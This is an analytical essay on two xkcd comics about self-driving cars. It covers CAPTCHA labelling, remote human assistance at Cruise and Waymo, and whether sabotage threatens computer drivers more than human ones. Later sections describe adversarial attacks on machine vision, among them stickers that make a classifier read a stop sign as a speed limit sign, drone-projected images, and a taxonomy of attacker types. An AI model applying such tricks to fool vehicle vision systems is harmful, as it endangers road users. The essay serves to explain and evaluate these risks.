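# Randall Munroe's xkcd comics on self-driving cars and attacks on machine vision

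## What the two comics show and say

Randall Munroe is an American cartoonist with a degree in physics who worked on robots for NASA before he turned to comics full time in late 2006. Since September 2005 he has published *xkcd*, a web comic of stick figures about science, mathematics and technology. Nearly every strip has a title text, an extra line that appears when the reader hovers over the drawing and usually extends the joke. Two strips, published less than five months apart, make short arguments about self-driving cars. "Self Driving" is about a car that relies on a stranger answering a web form. In "Self-Driving Issues" a character fears that people will trick self-driving cars into crashing, then notices that the same tricks would work on human drivers.

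When Munroe drew these comics, people used "self-driving" for two different products. Driver assistance takes over part of the work in a car whose human driver remains responsible. Tesla's Autopilot, as Holloway's *Self-Driving Cars* describes it, could steer within a lane, change lanes and park. A robotaxi is a taxi with no human driver inside. Carmakers were already selling driver assistance in 2017, but fully driverless cars were still in trials. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) listed them among technologies in research or small-scale pilots. By 2024, Waymo, a company that began inside Google, was offering commercial rides in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to The Ringer's *The Self-Driving Revolution Is Real—and It Could Be Spectacular* (2024).

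### "Self Driving" (no. 1897)

xkcd's *Self Driving* (2017) came out on 2 October 2017. It has a single frame, laid out like a page on a website. At the top is a request: to complete a registration, the visitor must tell the site whether the picture below contains a stop sign. The picture is grey and of poor quality. It shows a road, some trees and an eight-sided sign with a barely legible word on it, and the edges are dark, as if a car's headlights were the only light. Two buttons offer No and Yes. Beneath them is one more line: "Answer quickly – our self-driving car is almost at the intersection."

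Munroe writes in the caption that much of what is called "AI" is finding ways to "offload work onto random strangers". The title text of *Self Driving* is "'Crowdsourced steering' doesn't sound quite as appealing as 'self driving.'"

The web form is a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out programs that post spam. It is meant to be easy for people and hard for programs, and its name stands roughly for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". Google's version, reCAPTCHA, often shows a street photograph and has the visitor click every square that contains, say, a traffic sign.

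Each click also gives an image a label, a human answer such as "stop sign". Developers collect these labels to build an image classifier, a program that identifies what a new image shows. During training, the program guesses what each of a large number of labelled images shows, and a procedure compares each guess with the label and adjusts the program's internal numbers so that the next guess is a little closer. The developers then put the finished classifier to live use on images that nobody has labelled. According to *1897* on explain xkcd, a wiki where readers annotate every strip, Google first used CAPTCHA answers to read house numbers for its maps and later to identify vehicles and street signs.

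During training, a slow answer does no harm and a wrong one does little, since the developers can show the same picture to several people and use the majority answer. Munroe's joke combines training with driving by sending a single visitor's click straight to a car at a junction, which needs the answer within seconds. Contributors to explain xkcd point out that the visitor would probably answer too late, and that a dropped internet connection could kill someone. They compare the setup to a Wizard of Oz experiment, in which a hidden person does the work that the user believes a machine is doing.

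Passing a puzzle to a stranger in real time is a realistic idea, since spammers have done it to defeat CAPTCHAs. The same wiki page describes a game that offered pornographic pictures to players who solved a puzzle, while the program relayed the solution to the criminals' server. The comic's version is a joke only because a two-ton car needs the answer by a deadline.

A CAPTCHA is also an odd basis for a self-driving car, because it works only while programs fail it, and the car isn't safe until they can pass. By 2017, according to Brundage and colleagues, the best programs correctly sorted 98% of the images in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, up from roughly 70% about five years earlier. People sorted 95% correctly. Reading a half-lit sign from a moving car is harder than sorting photographs, but these scores make it hard to take the frame as a literal account of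 what software could not do.

The caption goes beyond the drawing. Read broadly, it means that products sold as artificial intelligence contain a great deal of work by people who never hear about it. Android Police (2017) read it that way the next day, as a dig at Google's use of CAPTCHA answers. Read narrowly, with the approaching junction in mind, it means that the car needs a person's help while driving. Evidence that people labelled the training images supports the broad reading but has no bearing on the narrow one. The title text goes further still, because nobody in the drawing steers the car. The stranger answers one yes-or-no question, and the car uses the answer without further help.

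### "Self-Driving Issues" (no. 1958)

The second strip, *Self-Driving Issues*, is dated 21 February 2018. It has four panels and three characters, whom readers call Cueball (who has a bare round head), Megan and White Hat.

Cueball begins alone, saying that he worries about the safety features of self-driving cars. In the second panel, standing between White Hat and Megan, he explains that anyone could make cars swerve and crash by painting fake lines on a road or dropping a pedestrian cutout in front of highway traffic. He asks what would prevent this. In the third panel, hand on chin, he reasons that those things would work on human drivers too, and asks what is stopping people now. A voice from outside the panel, which the transcript in explain xkcd's *1958* assigns to Megan, agrees that causing car crashes isn't hard. In the last panel White Hat supposes that most people aren't murderers.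 Cueball says he always forgets that, and Megan calls it "an underappreciated component of our road safety system".

In the title text, Munroe adds that if most people suddenly turn into murderers, "we'll need to push out a firmware update or something". Firmware is the software built into a device. The update could be for the cars, whose designers would have to stop counting on the goodwill of passers-by, or for the people, since Megan has just described them as a component of the system. Readers on the wiki argued for both interpretations.

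Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Fake lines or a cutout could make a self-driving car crash.
2. They could make a human driver crash as well.
3. They are cheap, and anyone can use them today.
4. Hardly anyone does.
5. So what protects drivers is mainly that few people want to kill them, and this protection remains when a computer takes the wheel.

Cueball gives the first two steps and Megan gives the third. Cueball implies the fourth when he asks "what's stopping people now?", and White Hat gives the first half of the fifth. The joke depends on the second half, but nobody in the strip says it.

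The argument depends largely on its choice of examples. Both tricks put something false on the road that a person driving at speed would plausibly react to as well. Neither involves an altered traffic sign, although that was the best-known worry about machine vision when the strip appeared. Step 2 is easy to accept for a cardboard pedestrian, but much harder to accept for a trick that works only on software, usually called an adversarial example.

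### Adversarial examples and the "Malicious Use" report

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. To fool an image classifier, the attacker works out which small changes to a picture will push the classifier towards a different answer, and makes only those. The altered picture looks the same to a person.

Brundage and colleagues applied the idea to cars, using the example of a stop sign image with a few pixels changed. People would still recognise the sign easily, but an AI system might take it for something else entirely. More generally, they write that AI systems can outperform people in many ways and yet fail "in ways that a human never would". Researchers had already shown in 2017 that stickers on a physical sign could have a similar effect.

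They make two further points that bear on Cueball's conversation. The first is that if many robots run identical software and meet the same stimulus, one attack could make them all fail together, in numbers that would otherwise be implausible. Human drivers do not share the same weaknesses so exactly.

The second is about motive, which White Hat treats as settled. Brundage and colleagues expect AI to make some people more willing to attack, because it lets them stay anonymous and keeps them at a distance from the victim. They also worry about the few people with extreme preferences, such as mass shooters, and the fact that "most people aren't murderers" offers no protection against them. But neither consideration distinguishes computer drivers very clearly from human ones. Their main example of distance is an assassin who uses an autonomous weapon, not someone who fools a car, and a person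 who paints a false line on a road is equally far from the victim whether a human or a computer is driving. The point about scale is a stronger objection to the comic.

The wiki explain xkcd reads the strip as a spoof of this report, in which homely sabotage and an absurd remedy stand in for the report's technical ones. It notes that the strip appeared one day after the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, co-released the report. The dates allow for this, but the timing is tighter than the wiki suggests. *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018), the announcement by OpenAI, one of the organisations involved, is dated 20 February. The Cambridge centre that also took part dates its copy of Brundage and colleagues to 21 February, the day of the comic itself. The first reader's comment on the strip went up at 05:47 UTC that day, before 1 a.m. on the American east coast, where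 Munroe lives. He would have had about a day at most to see the report, or news of it, and to write and draw a reply.

That is feasible for a stick-figure strip, but nothing in the strip refers to the report, and its two tricks differ from the report's stop sign example. Worry about fooling self-driving cars was common enough by then to prompt a comic without any one publication. Readers have inferred the link, and Munroe does not appear to have confirmed it.

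### What can be attributed to Munroe

The two comics differ in how much they reveal about Munroe's opinion. No character speaks in "Self Driving", so its caption is close to a direct statement from Munroe, though it is still a joke. In "Self-Driving Issues", characters speak every line inside the panels. Megan says that causing crashes "isn't hard", and Munroe gives no figures to support her claim. The title text may not be in Munroe's own voice either, since one reader on the wiki reads it as Cueball speaking.

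Munroe seems not to have discussed either strip in public. Self-driving cars don't come up in IEEE Spectrum's 2019 *Q&A* with him or in TED's *Randall Munroe answers your wildest questions* (2022).

Munroe has, however, written about robots in his own voice. In *Robot Apocalypse*, an undated answer to a reader who wondered how long humanity would survive a revolt of the machines, he mentions that his degree project was on robotic navigation and that his first job after college was with robots at NASA. He disclaims any expertise but draws a lesson from that experience: "Robots never, ever work right." He adds that few of the cars of the day could sense where they were going without a human at the wheel. "Self Driving" plays on the same doubt.

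The *Category:Self-driving cars* page on the wiki explain xkcd lists 13 strips. In one of them, "Driving" (August 2015), a prankster sends off a stranger's car with a rock as its passenger. The others include "Self-Driving Car Milestones" (December 2017), a list that runs from emergency braking to cars that argue about ethics on Facebook; "Fatal Crash Rate" (May 2018), a set of graphs; and "Machine Learning Captcha" (November 2019), in which the test is to pick out the places one would hide from a robot uprising.

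"Fatal Crash Rate" is the closest Munroe comes to a forecast. Writing in the first person, he plots his own chance of being in a fatal crash over his lifetime. The curve divides in the late 2020s. On one branch, self-driving cars have become safe and widely adopted ("assuming that happens", he adds) and crashes are rare, while on the other he continues to face the risk. In the caption, he describes how strange it feels to wonder whether everyone will be able to stop driving before his own fatal crash. So within three months of "Self-Driving Issues", Munroe was treating human drivers as the danger and self-driving cars as something that might remove it, though he was not counting on that.

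"Driving" fits less well with White Hat's reassurance. The prankster, a regular character whom readers call Black Hat, buckles the rock into a car that somebody has left running and orders the car to drive to Anchorage, Alaska. He exploits a weakness that a human driver would not have, and he does it for amusement, not to kill anyone. A road safety system that relies on murderers being rare does not protect against him.

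## "Self Driving": how far the cars depend on human help

Nobody has produced public evidence that the CAPTCHA answers Munroe joked about ever reached a self-driving car. The companies confirm that people help their cars during the drive, but they won't disclose how often.

### CAPTCHA answers as training data

reCAPTCHA began in 2007 as a way to digitise books. Each test showed two words from a scanned page. The system already knew one of them and used it to check the visitor. The other was a word that had defeated text-reading software, usually because two programs had read it differently. Each program's reading counted for half a point and each visitor's answer for one, and the system accepted a reading once it had 2.5 points. Two visitors who agreed with one of the programs were therefore enough to settle a word. In 2012 Google added pictures from Street View, its collection of street-level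 photographs, and visitors began to pick out crosswalks and street lights.

Munroe's form would fail as a CAPTCHA because it has no equivalent of the known word. Its only picture is one the car needs the visitor to identify, so the site cannot tell whether the visitor has passed.

Google was open about reusing the answers. By 2016 its reCAPTCHA page told visitors that their effort helped digitise text, annotate images and build datasets for machine learning. That description could include self-driving cars but doesn't mention them, and journalists made the connection. TechRadar's *Captcha if you can* told readers they were playing "a very small role in piloting a driverless car". The idea is plausible, since Google and Waymo share a parent company, Alphabet, and a car's image classifier needs labelled street photographs.

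When the journalist Mark Healy asked Waymo about the link, the company declined to confirm it and said only that it labelled images by many different methods. The engineers Healy consulted were guessing. Michael Cutter, who ran computer vision at an agricultural technology company, couldn't imagine Google wasting such valuable data and suspected that it used the answers to double-check its classifiers. Another engineer pointed to software that generates its own training images and hardly needs human confirmation. In 2021 a Google spokesperson denied that the answers trained Waymo's cars and said that Google used them only to improve Google Maps.

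The claim that CAPTCHA users trained Waymo's cars still rests only on its plausibility, though the company's denial does not disprove it. The caption's broader point about offloading work does not depend on that claim. *Dazed & Confused*, a 2023 paper on a 13-month study of reCAPTCHA's second version, estimated that people had spent about 819 million unpaid hours on the tests.

The same study argued that the tests gave websites little protection against programs. Contributors to explain xkcd list the version with road-image puzzles as "beaten" as of November 2024, though they cite no experiment. Software that passes these tests can answer the kind of question in Munroe's frame without human help. Cars still have difficulty with unusual scenes, and the companies do call on people for those.

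### Cruise in 2023

The industry distinguishes two kinds of human help. In remote assistance, a car signals for help and a person elsewhere sends it guidance, but the car still drives itself. In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls the steering or speed.

Remote assistance became a public controversy because of Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors. Cruise grounded all of its nearly 1,000 vehicles after one was in a serious collision with a pedestrian in October 2023 (Michigan Public, 2023). In early November, the New York Times reported that Cruise had 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. It also reported, citing two people familiar with the company, that workers stepped in every 2.5 to five miles.

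In *Could Cruise be the Theranos of AI?*, Marcus compared Cruise to Theranos, the blood-testing start-up that deceived investors about what its technology could do. He agreed with the roboticist Rodney Brooks that the word "autonomous" barely applied to such cars. Missy Cummings, a safety expert, told him that remote operators could be "the dark secret of ALL self-driving". But Marcus warned that nobody outside Cruise knew what the interventions were, and that they might be trivial.

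Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, replied in an internet forum comment reported by Teslarati. He wrote that the newspaper's figure counted how often the cars opened a session with an assistant, and that the cars resolved many of those sessions themselves before anyone looked. He said the cars were under assistance 2–4% of the time, low enough that the company saw little financial reason to reduce it much further. In Gizmodo's *Cruise Robotaxis Require Remote Human Assistance Every 4 to 5 Miles*, a spokesperson confirmed the frequency in the headline and said that the cars often requested help before it was certain they needed it, for instance when construction blocked the way or when they needed help "identifying an object".

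The figure of 1.5 workers per vehicle covers the whole operations staff, so it doesn't mean that every car had its own hidden driver. Cruise said that one remote assistant typically served 15 to 20 cars. If each car needed help 2–4% of the time, that assistant would be busy for between 30% and 80% of a shift. Cruise's numbers are at least consistent with each other, and they imply that assistants answered questions from many cars in turn, since no one could drive 15 cars at once.

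### What seven companies told Senator Markey

In February 2026 Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, sent the same questions to seven companies that operate self-driving vehicles. Six answered that their human assistants only advise the vehicles. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) likens the assistants for Aurora's driverless trucks to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. If an assistant fails to reply, the truck should make a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

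Waymo's letter, dated 17 February, contains the most detail. The company had more than 3,000 cars and about 70 assistants on duty at any time, or roughly 43 cars per assistant. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines, the rest in Arizona and Michigan. They don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and the next free assistant responds. The median one-way signal delay is about 150 milliseconds for the American centres and 250 for those abroad. Waymo wrote that its software can reject the advice and resolves the "vast majority" of requests before an assistant answers.

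Waymo has 43 cars for each assistant, compared with Cruise's 15 to 20, but its cars may not need less help per mile. Seventy people on duty around the clock supply about 42 million seconds of attention a week, and Waymo's cars drove just over 4 million miles in that time, so about ten seconds were available per mile. Cruise's cars used between five and ten seconds per mile if they averaged 15 miles an hour. Waymo's assistants are surely not busy every second, and some of their work is checking whether a car is clean or empty, but the staffing level doesn't show how much less than ten seconds the cars use. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen "materially" but withheld the rate as a trade secret.

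Tesla was the only company to report remote driving. Its operators may take direct control as a last resort, but only when the car is stopped or nearly stopped, and the software then limits them to 10 miles an hour. Tesla allows this so that an operator can move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool with a similar purpose, which lets staff prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but had never used it outside training.

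The table combines the letters with figures that the companies later gave to Markey's staff.

| Company | Location of assistants | Remote driving | One-way signal delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas, Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140 ms; worst case 500 ms |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 ms from car to assistant, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 ms |
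| Tesla | Texas, California | Last resort, up to 10 mph | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | No; 2 mph tool unused outside training | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) |
| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 ms |

The main finding of the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), published on 31 March, is that all seven companies refused to disclose how often their remote assistants intervene. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants had no US driver's licence. It requires its staff in the Philippines to hold a Philippine licence and trains them in American road rules. The investigators found no federal standard for remote assistance, so each company had set its own limits on delay. In a statement from his office (2026), Markey asked the road safety regulator to investigate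 and promised a bill to regulate remote assistance. Concern about the Philippine centres was bipartisan. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that Buddy Carter, a Republican congressman, had already requested a federal investigation of them.

Remote help comes too late for an emergency wherever the assistant sits, which weakens the complaint about signal delay. A car going 35 miles an hour travels about eight metres while a signal goes to the Philippines and back. But the assistant also has to look at the picture and decide, and Waymo says the whole exchange takes "a matter of seconds". In five seconds the same car travels almost 80 metres. Waymo writes that it did not design the requests for avoiding collisions.

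### The school bus in Austin

The best-documented case of a remote assistant's mistake resembles Munroe's drawing and took place in Austin, Texas. Officials there had counted 19 or more occasions in that school year when a Waymo car broke the law by driving past a school bus, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to update their software.

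A month later, on the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car approached a school bus that had stopped to pick up children. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the events from video. According to its report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out.

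Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car did. The NTSB's account is preliminary, and the agency has not yet determined the cause. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the agency is also investigating a later case, in which a Waymo car passed another Austin school bus on 25 March.

Markey's staff cite the January case as evidence against the companies' assurance that their software ignores dangerous advice. They also ask whether the assistant had a US licence or was looking at an outdated picture. The assistant was in Novi, not the Philippines, so overseas staffing cannot have caused this error.

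The objection about dangerous advice is harder to answer. In Waymo's own example of its software overruling an assistant, the assistant suggested a path, but the car detected a cyclist about to enter it and waited. The sensors could check that advice against something in the road. In Austin, the car behaved correctly until an assistant gave a wrong answer to its question about what it was looking at. The car presumably asked because its own reading was uncertain, so it had little to check the answer against. The safeguard can prevent a collision with an object the car has detected, but it may not catch a wrong answer about what something means.

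### How much the help matters

The critics have bigger concerns than the number of assistants. Companies promise to remove human error from driving, yet they rely on people when the software's confidence is lowest, and those people can make mistakes too. Assistants see the street only through the car's sensors and have little time to study it. Many companies have designed their cars to pull over if they lose contact with the assistants, which Markey's staff take as a sign that the cars depend on them. The public can't judge any of this while the companies keep the figures secret.

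The companies reply that asking for advice doesn't mean a car can't drive itself. The software often asks as a precaution, and it keeps steering and braking while it waits. If nobody replies, the car can stop safely. On this view, counting requests penalises caution, because a company could lower the number by letting its cars guess. Waymo prefers to be judged by results. It reports that over its first 127 million driverless miles, its cars had 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers had in the same areas.

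A raw count of requests would prove little, as the companies say. But Markey had also asked how often a person's input changed what the car was going to do, which is a much better measure of dependence, and no company disclosed that either. Motional came closest to publishing a trend. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. This suggests that its software has learned to get around obstacles, but because the figures are shares of sessions, they don't show that the total has fallen.

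### How closely the comic fits

Waymo's car in Austin did what Munroe had imagined when it sent a distant person a yes-or-no question about a kind of stop sign and acted on the reply. Such help can also supply training data, as CAPTCHAs do. Motional wrote in its letter that the path plans its assistants review during a drive can later become training data, so a decision that helps one car can later help train the whole fleet.

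The differences are in who answers and what happens while the car waits:

- The assistants are paid, trained staff. Waymo tests applicants for drugs, colour blindness and spatial recognition, and requires five years of clean driving. They know that a car is asking.
- The car in the comic keeps moving towards the junction. The one in Austin had stopped, and would have done no harm by waiting longer.
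- Munroe's car has only the stranger's answer to go on. The real ones have their own sensors and can refuse advice that would cause a collision.

The title text is the least accurate part of the comic. "Crowdsourced steering" implies that a crowd steers the cars, but only Tesla's operators ever steer them, even briefly. Readers still liked the line, and Android Police shared it in 2017 with the comment "so very true".

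Readers on explain xkcd disagreed about who was being asked. One first thought the car's own passengers saw the form, then decided that it went to an unconnected stranger while the passengers sat "blissfully unaware". Another had always thought it went to a stranger. Real robotaxis send the question to someone outside the car, which is closer to the stranger reading, although Tesla's passengers can also call an operator themselves.

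In November 2023, days after the report about Cruise, an anonymous reader wrote under the comic: "And now it seems to have become a real thing. Oops?" The comment is followed by the newspaper's passage about 1.5 workers per vehicle. The reader was right about the remote questions and answers, but Cruise's helpers were workers rather than the random strangers in the comic. A reader called Rtanenbaum had come closer on the day the comic appeared, noting that recognition programs often give a confidence level with their results, so a self-driving car might conceivably have a person check its interpretation of a scene.

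## "Self-Driving Issues": the case that human drivers are just as exposed

"Self Driving" shows a stranger helping a car. In "Self-Driving Issues," the characters worry that strangers might sabotage self-driving cars, but they talk themselves out of it in four panels. Their reasoning implies that self-driving cars add little danger of sabotage, since few people want to kill and replacing the driver with a computer doesn't change that.

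The argument is strongest as a comparison. Self-driving cars only need to be as hard to fool as the drivers they replace.

Solaric, a reader of Schneier's security blog, made this case most fully, though without mentioning the comic. Schneier (2019) had reported in *Another Attack Against Driverless Cars* that researchers fooled a car's sign recognition with images projected from a drone, and Solaric asked why it mattered. Solaric wrote that an attacker can already paint over lines or swap road signs, and that society relies on most people not trying to murder anyone and punishes those who do. By Solaric's figures, road crashes kill 1.25 to 1.5 million people a year, and people accept that because motor transport is so valuable. By this argument, a kind of attack that nobody worries about when humans drive is a poor reason to keep computers from driving.

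Solaric made one exception, for remote attacks over a network, calling them "a real concern and a novel threat scenario". Physical attacks are different because they are hard to scale and hard to carry out anonymously. Both of Cueball's tricks are physical, so the exception doesn't affect the comic's examples, but it does limit how far the argument extends.

### How easily people fall for the tricks

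Contributors to explain xkcd dispute the claim that people are equally vulnerable. They think a person would see through many fakes that could deceive a computer, such as a fake sign or a fake child. They suggest that an attacker could put up a sign in distorted, CAPTCHA-like lettering that only people could read. Another reader answered that both people and computers would dismiss the sign as fake, and that people might crash while staring at it.

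A reader called Hkmaly offered a better defence of Munroe on the day the strip appeared. Hkmaly agreed that computers are generally easier to fool, but made an exception for situations that demand a quick reaction. If someone throws a cardboard pedestrian onto the road, a human driver will recognise it as cardboard too late to avoid crashing. This argument fits the cutout better than the painted lines, which a driver may see from some way off and have time to doubt.

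Drivers already encounter accidental versions of both tricks. In *An under-appreciated safety feature of our roads*, a Car Talk forum thread about the comic, one reader described driving past a yard with about four artificial deer and having to look hard to tell whether they were real. Another complained about people who put reflectors in the eyes of such deer and stand them near the road, though neither reader reported a crash.

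Old lane markings that show through after roadworks, especially in rain or awkward light, are an accidental version of the fake line. A reader on explain xkcd worried about these "ghost" lines in 2020. The reader reasoned that if they often caused crashes, lawsuits would have led construction companies to remove them properly. Since the lines are still there, either they do little harm or the harm is hard to prove in court, and the reader didn't know which. If human drivers mostly cope with misleading lines, Cueball was too quick to say that his painted ones would work on people.

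### Why an attacker would choose a crude trick

The closest scholarly counterpart to the comic came out five months after it. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, examined how researchers justify their work on defending classifiers against adversarial examples. The authors, from Google Brain and Princeton, found that well over fifty recent papers used roughly the same rules. The attacker receives an image at random and may change it only very slightly. Many of these papers presented their defences as a contribution to security, so Gilmer and colleagues asked which real attackers would have to work under such rules. They sorted attackers by what each is free to do:

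| Type of attack | What the attacker may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Change a given input in ways no person can detect | They found no convincing one |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Change a given input freely, as long as its content survives | Pirates crop a pay-per-view boxing match to get it past a copyright filter |
| Non-suspicious input | Make any input that looks real to a person | A banned visitor wears a disguise that must get past both guards and a face-recognition camera |
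| Content-constrained input | Make any input that carries a required content | A spammer writes an email that must still deliver its advertisement |
| Unconstrained input | Make anything at all | A thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The defence papers come closest to assuming an indistinguishable perturbation, the only type that lacks a convincing example. Perhaps their most common illustration is a stop sign with tiny alterations that fool a self-driving car. But someone who wants cars to crash at a junction has little need to make the changes tiny. Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of a different sign or knock it over.

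Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking over a stop sign requires no knowledge of machine learning, works in any light and from any angle, and is "100% successful" at tricking the model. Subtly altering the sign takes effort and expertise, and may not work on the system in a real car. They apply the same reasoning to drivers who want to avoid traffic-camera fines. Since people can review the photographs, a driver does better with a spray that makes the number plate unreadable to everyone than with a pattern that confuses only the software. These examples explain why an attacker might prefer the kind of trick Cueball noticed, which works on people as well as computers.

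They conclude that cars have to cope with missing or misleading signs anyway. Wind blows signs over, some junctions lack a sign they should have, and pedestrians wear T-shirts with road signs printed on them. Designers must therefore build cars that stay safe when the classifier makes a mistake or there is no sign to see, which also gives the cars some protection against sabotage. This is more reassuring than White Hat's argument because it doesn't depend on anybody's goodwill.

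Gilmer and colleagues criticise how researchers motivate their defences, but they still think the errors that attackers find are worth removing where possible. They agree with Cueball that people are fallible too, citing camouflage, smoke and mirrors, and an experiment in which altered images fooled people who had little time to look. But they warn that learned systems may fail in ways that "do not follow historical patterns of human, or even software, failures", a possibility the comic leaves out. They are not known to have drawn on the comic, which is not among their 123 references.

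The 100% figure applies only to hiding the sign from the classifier. Whether a crash follows depends on what drivers do at a junction with a missing sign, a situation human drivers faced near Tampa, Florida, in 1996.

### The stop sign near Tampa

Shortly before midnight on 7 February 1996, three 18-year-old men drove into a rural junction without stopping. A heavy truck that had the right of way hit their car from the side and killed all three. Investigators found the junction's stop sign lying on the ground nearby.

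The suspects were three housemates, aged 19 and 20, who admitted stealing about 20 road signs in the area. One of them said they had done it "for a rush", according to the Los Angeles Times' *For Fallen Stop Sign, Vandals Face Life*. All three denied touching the sign at the junction. In May 1997 a jury convicted them of manslaughter and grand theft, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, with 15 suspended. The Spokesman-Review's *Vandals Get 15 Years For Fatal Prank* reports that the judge told one defendant he didn't believe "for one minute" that they had pulled up signs intending to cause anyone's death.

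An appeal court overturned the manslaughter convictions. The prosecution had no fingerprints from the sign and no eyewitness. It relied on a friend of the defendants to connect the thefts with the fallen sign, and he said of the timing, "I believe they said the day before." In her closing speech, the prosecutor told the jury that he was "relatively certain". She also urged jurors to watch one defendant's eyes on video, treating a deputy's remarks about body language as expert evidence. Writing for the court in *Miller v. State*, Davis (2001) held that these errors required a new trial in an "extremely close case". One of the three judges thought the trial court should have acquitted the defendants of manslaughter.

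Prosecutors dropped the manslaughter charges in May 2001. The National Registry of Exonerations lists false testimony and official misconduct as contributing factors. After the trial, the friend said he had lied about the timing because the prosecutor threatened him, but she denied threatening him. Several witnesses said the sign had been down for days before the crash. Another driver had seen a truck backing towards the sign the day before, and found the sign on the ground when he returned after lunch. A defence expert believed something had pushed the sign over, while a prosecution expert believed somebody had pulled it out. Nobody has established how the sign came down, and it may have been an accident.

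The case partly supports Megan's remark that causing crashes isn't hard. Removing a sign is easy, and one missing sign was enough for three people to die. But removing a sign doesn't reliably kill people. At least 11 of the trial witnesses had noticed the fallen sign in the 24 hours before the crash, and one of the defence lawyers stressed that other people had driven through the junction unharmed.

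White Hat's explanation fares worse, because neither side's account includes a murderer. If the prosecution was right, souvenir thieves caused three deaths without meaning to, and if the truck knocked the sign over, there was no attacker.

People who take road signs aren't rare either. One defence lawyer told the Los Angeles Times that half the pool of potential jurors admitted having taken one, as did three of the six people who sat on the jury. A county engineer estimated that a quarter of all road signs put up in the area end up vandalised, knocked down or stolen. The small number of murderers therefore can't be the main reason why missing signs seldom cause deaths. Much of the reason must be that drivers slow down, look and get through the junction without the sign. Gilmer and colleagues say self-driving cars should do the same.

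### Murderers and pranksters

Two days after the strip appeared, Brasuell (2018), in *Friday Funny*, shared it on the urban-planning website Planetizen as possibly "one of those uncomfortable laughs", and took it to be about how much people trust one another whenever they go out among cars. One reader in the Car Talk thread called it a great comic but was not reassured, and thought it pointed to "a real problem with driverless cars", namely how they will handle ambiguous situations.

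Commenters on Boing Boing's *Machine learning models keep getting spoofed by adversarial attacks* (2018) disagreed about motive. One reader posted a link to the comic. Another made the same argument without linking to it, writing that people could also design stop signs to fool human drivers, "but we don't do that". A third replied that "Randall's thinking is kind of wrong here", arguing that people seldom try to kill each other but often do stupid things that get others killed, and that a young person looking for a laugh may not think through what happens when a car ignores a stop sign.

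The judge in the Tampa case likewise saw no intent to kill in the people he sentenced. Everyday vandalism makes the reader's point believable. One commenter in the same discussion guessed that people had altered about half the stop signs in Portland, or maybe fewer. Another remembered somebody using reflective tape to turn STOP into SLOP. Such jokes are fairly safe with human drivers, who can still recognise the sign. These pranksters are not murderers, so White Hat's observation is no reason to expect them to stop when some of the passing drivers are computers.

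A weaker form of the comic's argument can survive this objection. Pranksters, like murderers, were on the roads before self-driving cars, so their existence alone doesn't make the cars more dangerous. The danger grows only if pranks do more damage to computer drivers than to human drivers, or if computer drivers attract more pranks.

### What the argument assumes

The harm from sabotage is roughly the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that succeed and by the number of people hurt each time. Self-driving cars add little to that harm only if three assumptions hold.

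- **The same tricks work equally well on both kinds of driver.** A commenter on Schneier's blog objected that cars react to things people cannot perceive. Solaric answered that there are endless ways to attack human senses too. That is true, but it doesn't show that people and computers are equally easy to fool.

- **The number and motives of attackers stay the same.** People may treat a computer differently even if they have no wish to hurt anyone. The first reply in the Car Talk thread predicted that pedestrians would step in front of self-driving cars because they know the cars will stop, and that this would gridlock cities. Few people would try it with an impatient taxi driver.

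- **The cost, the reach and the risk of being caught stay the same.** Another of Schneier's readers, Thunderbird, argued that people would notice and report a repainted road. Tampa is a warning against counting on that, since the witnesses who noticed the fallen sign had not reported it. Thunderbird's point about reach is stronger: a mugger with a knife can rob only one person at a time, but automation lets crime scale. Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, likewise wrote that security depends on whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models. Someone who unbolts a stop sign endangers the people who use one junction, while a trick that exploits an error common to many cars could work wherever those cars drive.

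## The case that machine vision has weaknesses of its own

Cueball's two tricks would worry any driver. The case against the comic depends on tricks that a human driver would not notice, which researchers have looked for mostly on road signs.

### Altered stop signs

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, put black and white stickers on a real stop sign and filmed it from a moving car. An image classifier classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames and in every photograph taken in the laboratory. The stickers resembled graffiti, which people expect to see on signs and ignore.

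Schneier (2017) wrote in *Confusing Self-Driving Cars by Altering Road Signs* that the stickers confused the software of self-driving cars, but the team that designed them had not tested any such software. The team had built two classifiers of its own and used full knowledge of how those classifiers worked to design the stickers. It cropped each picture to the sign before passing it to the classifier.

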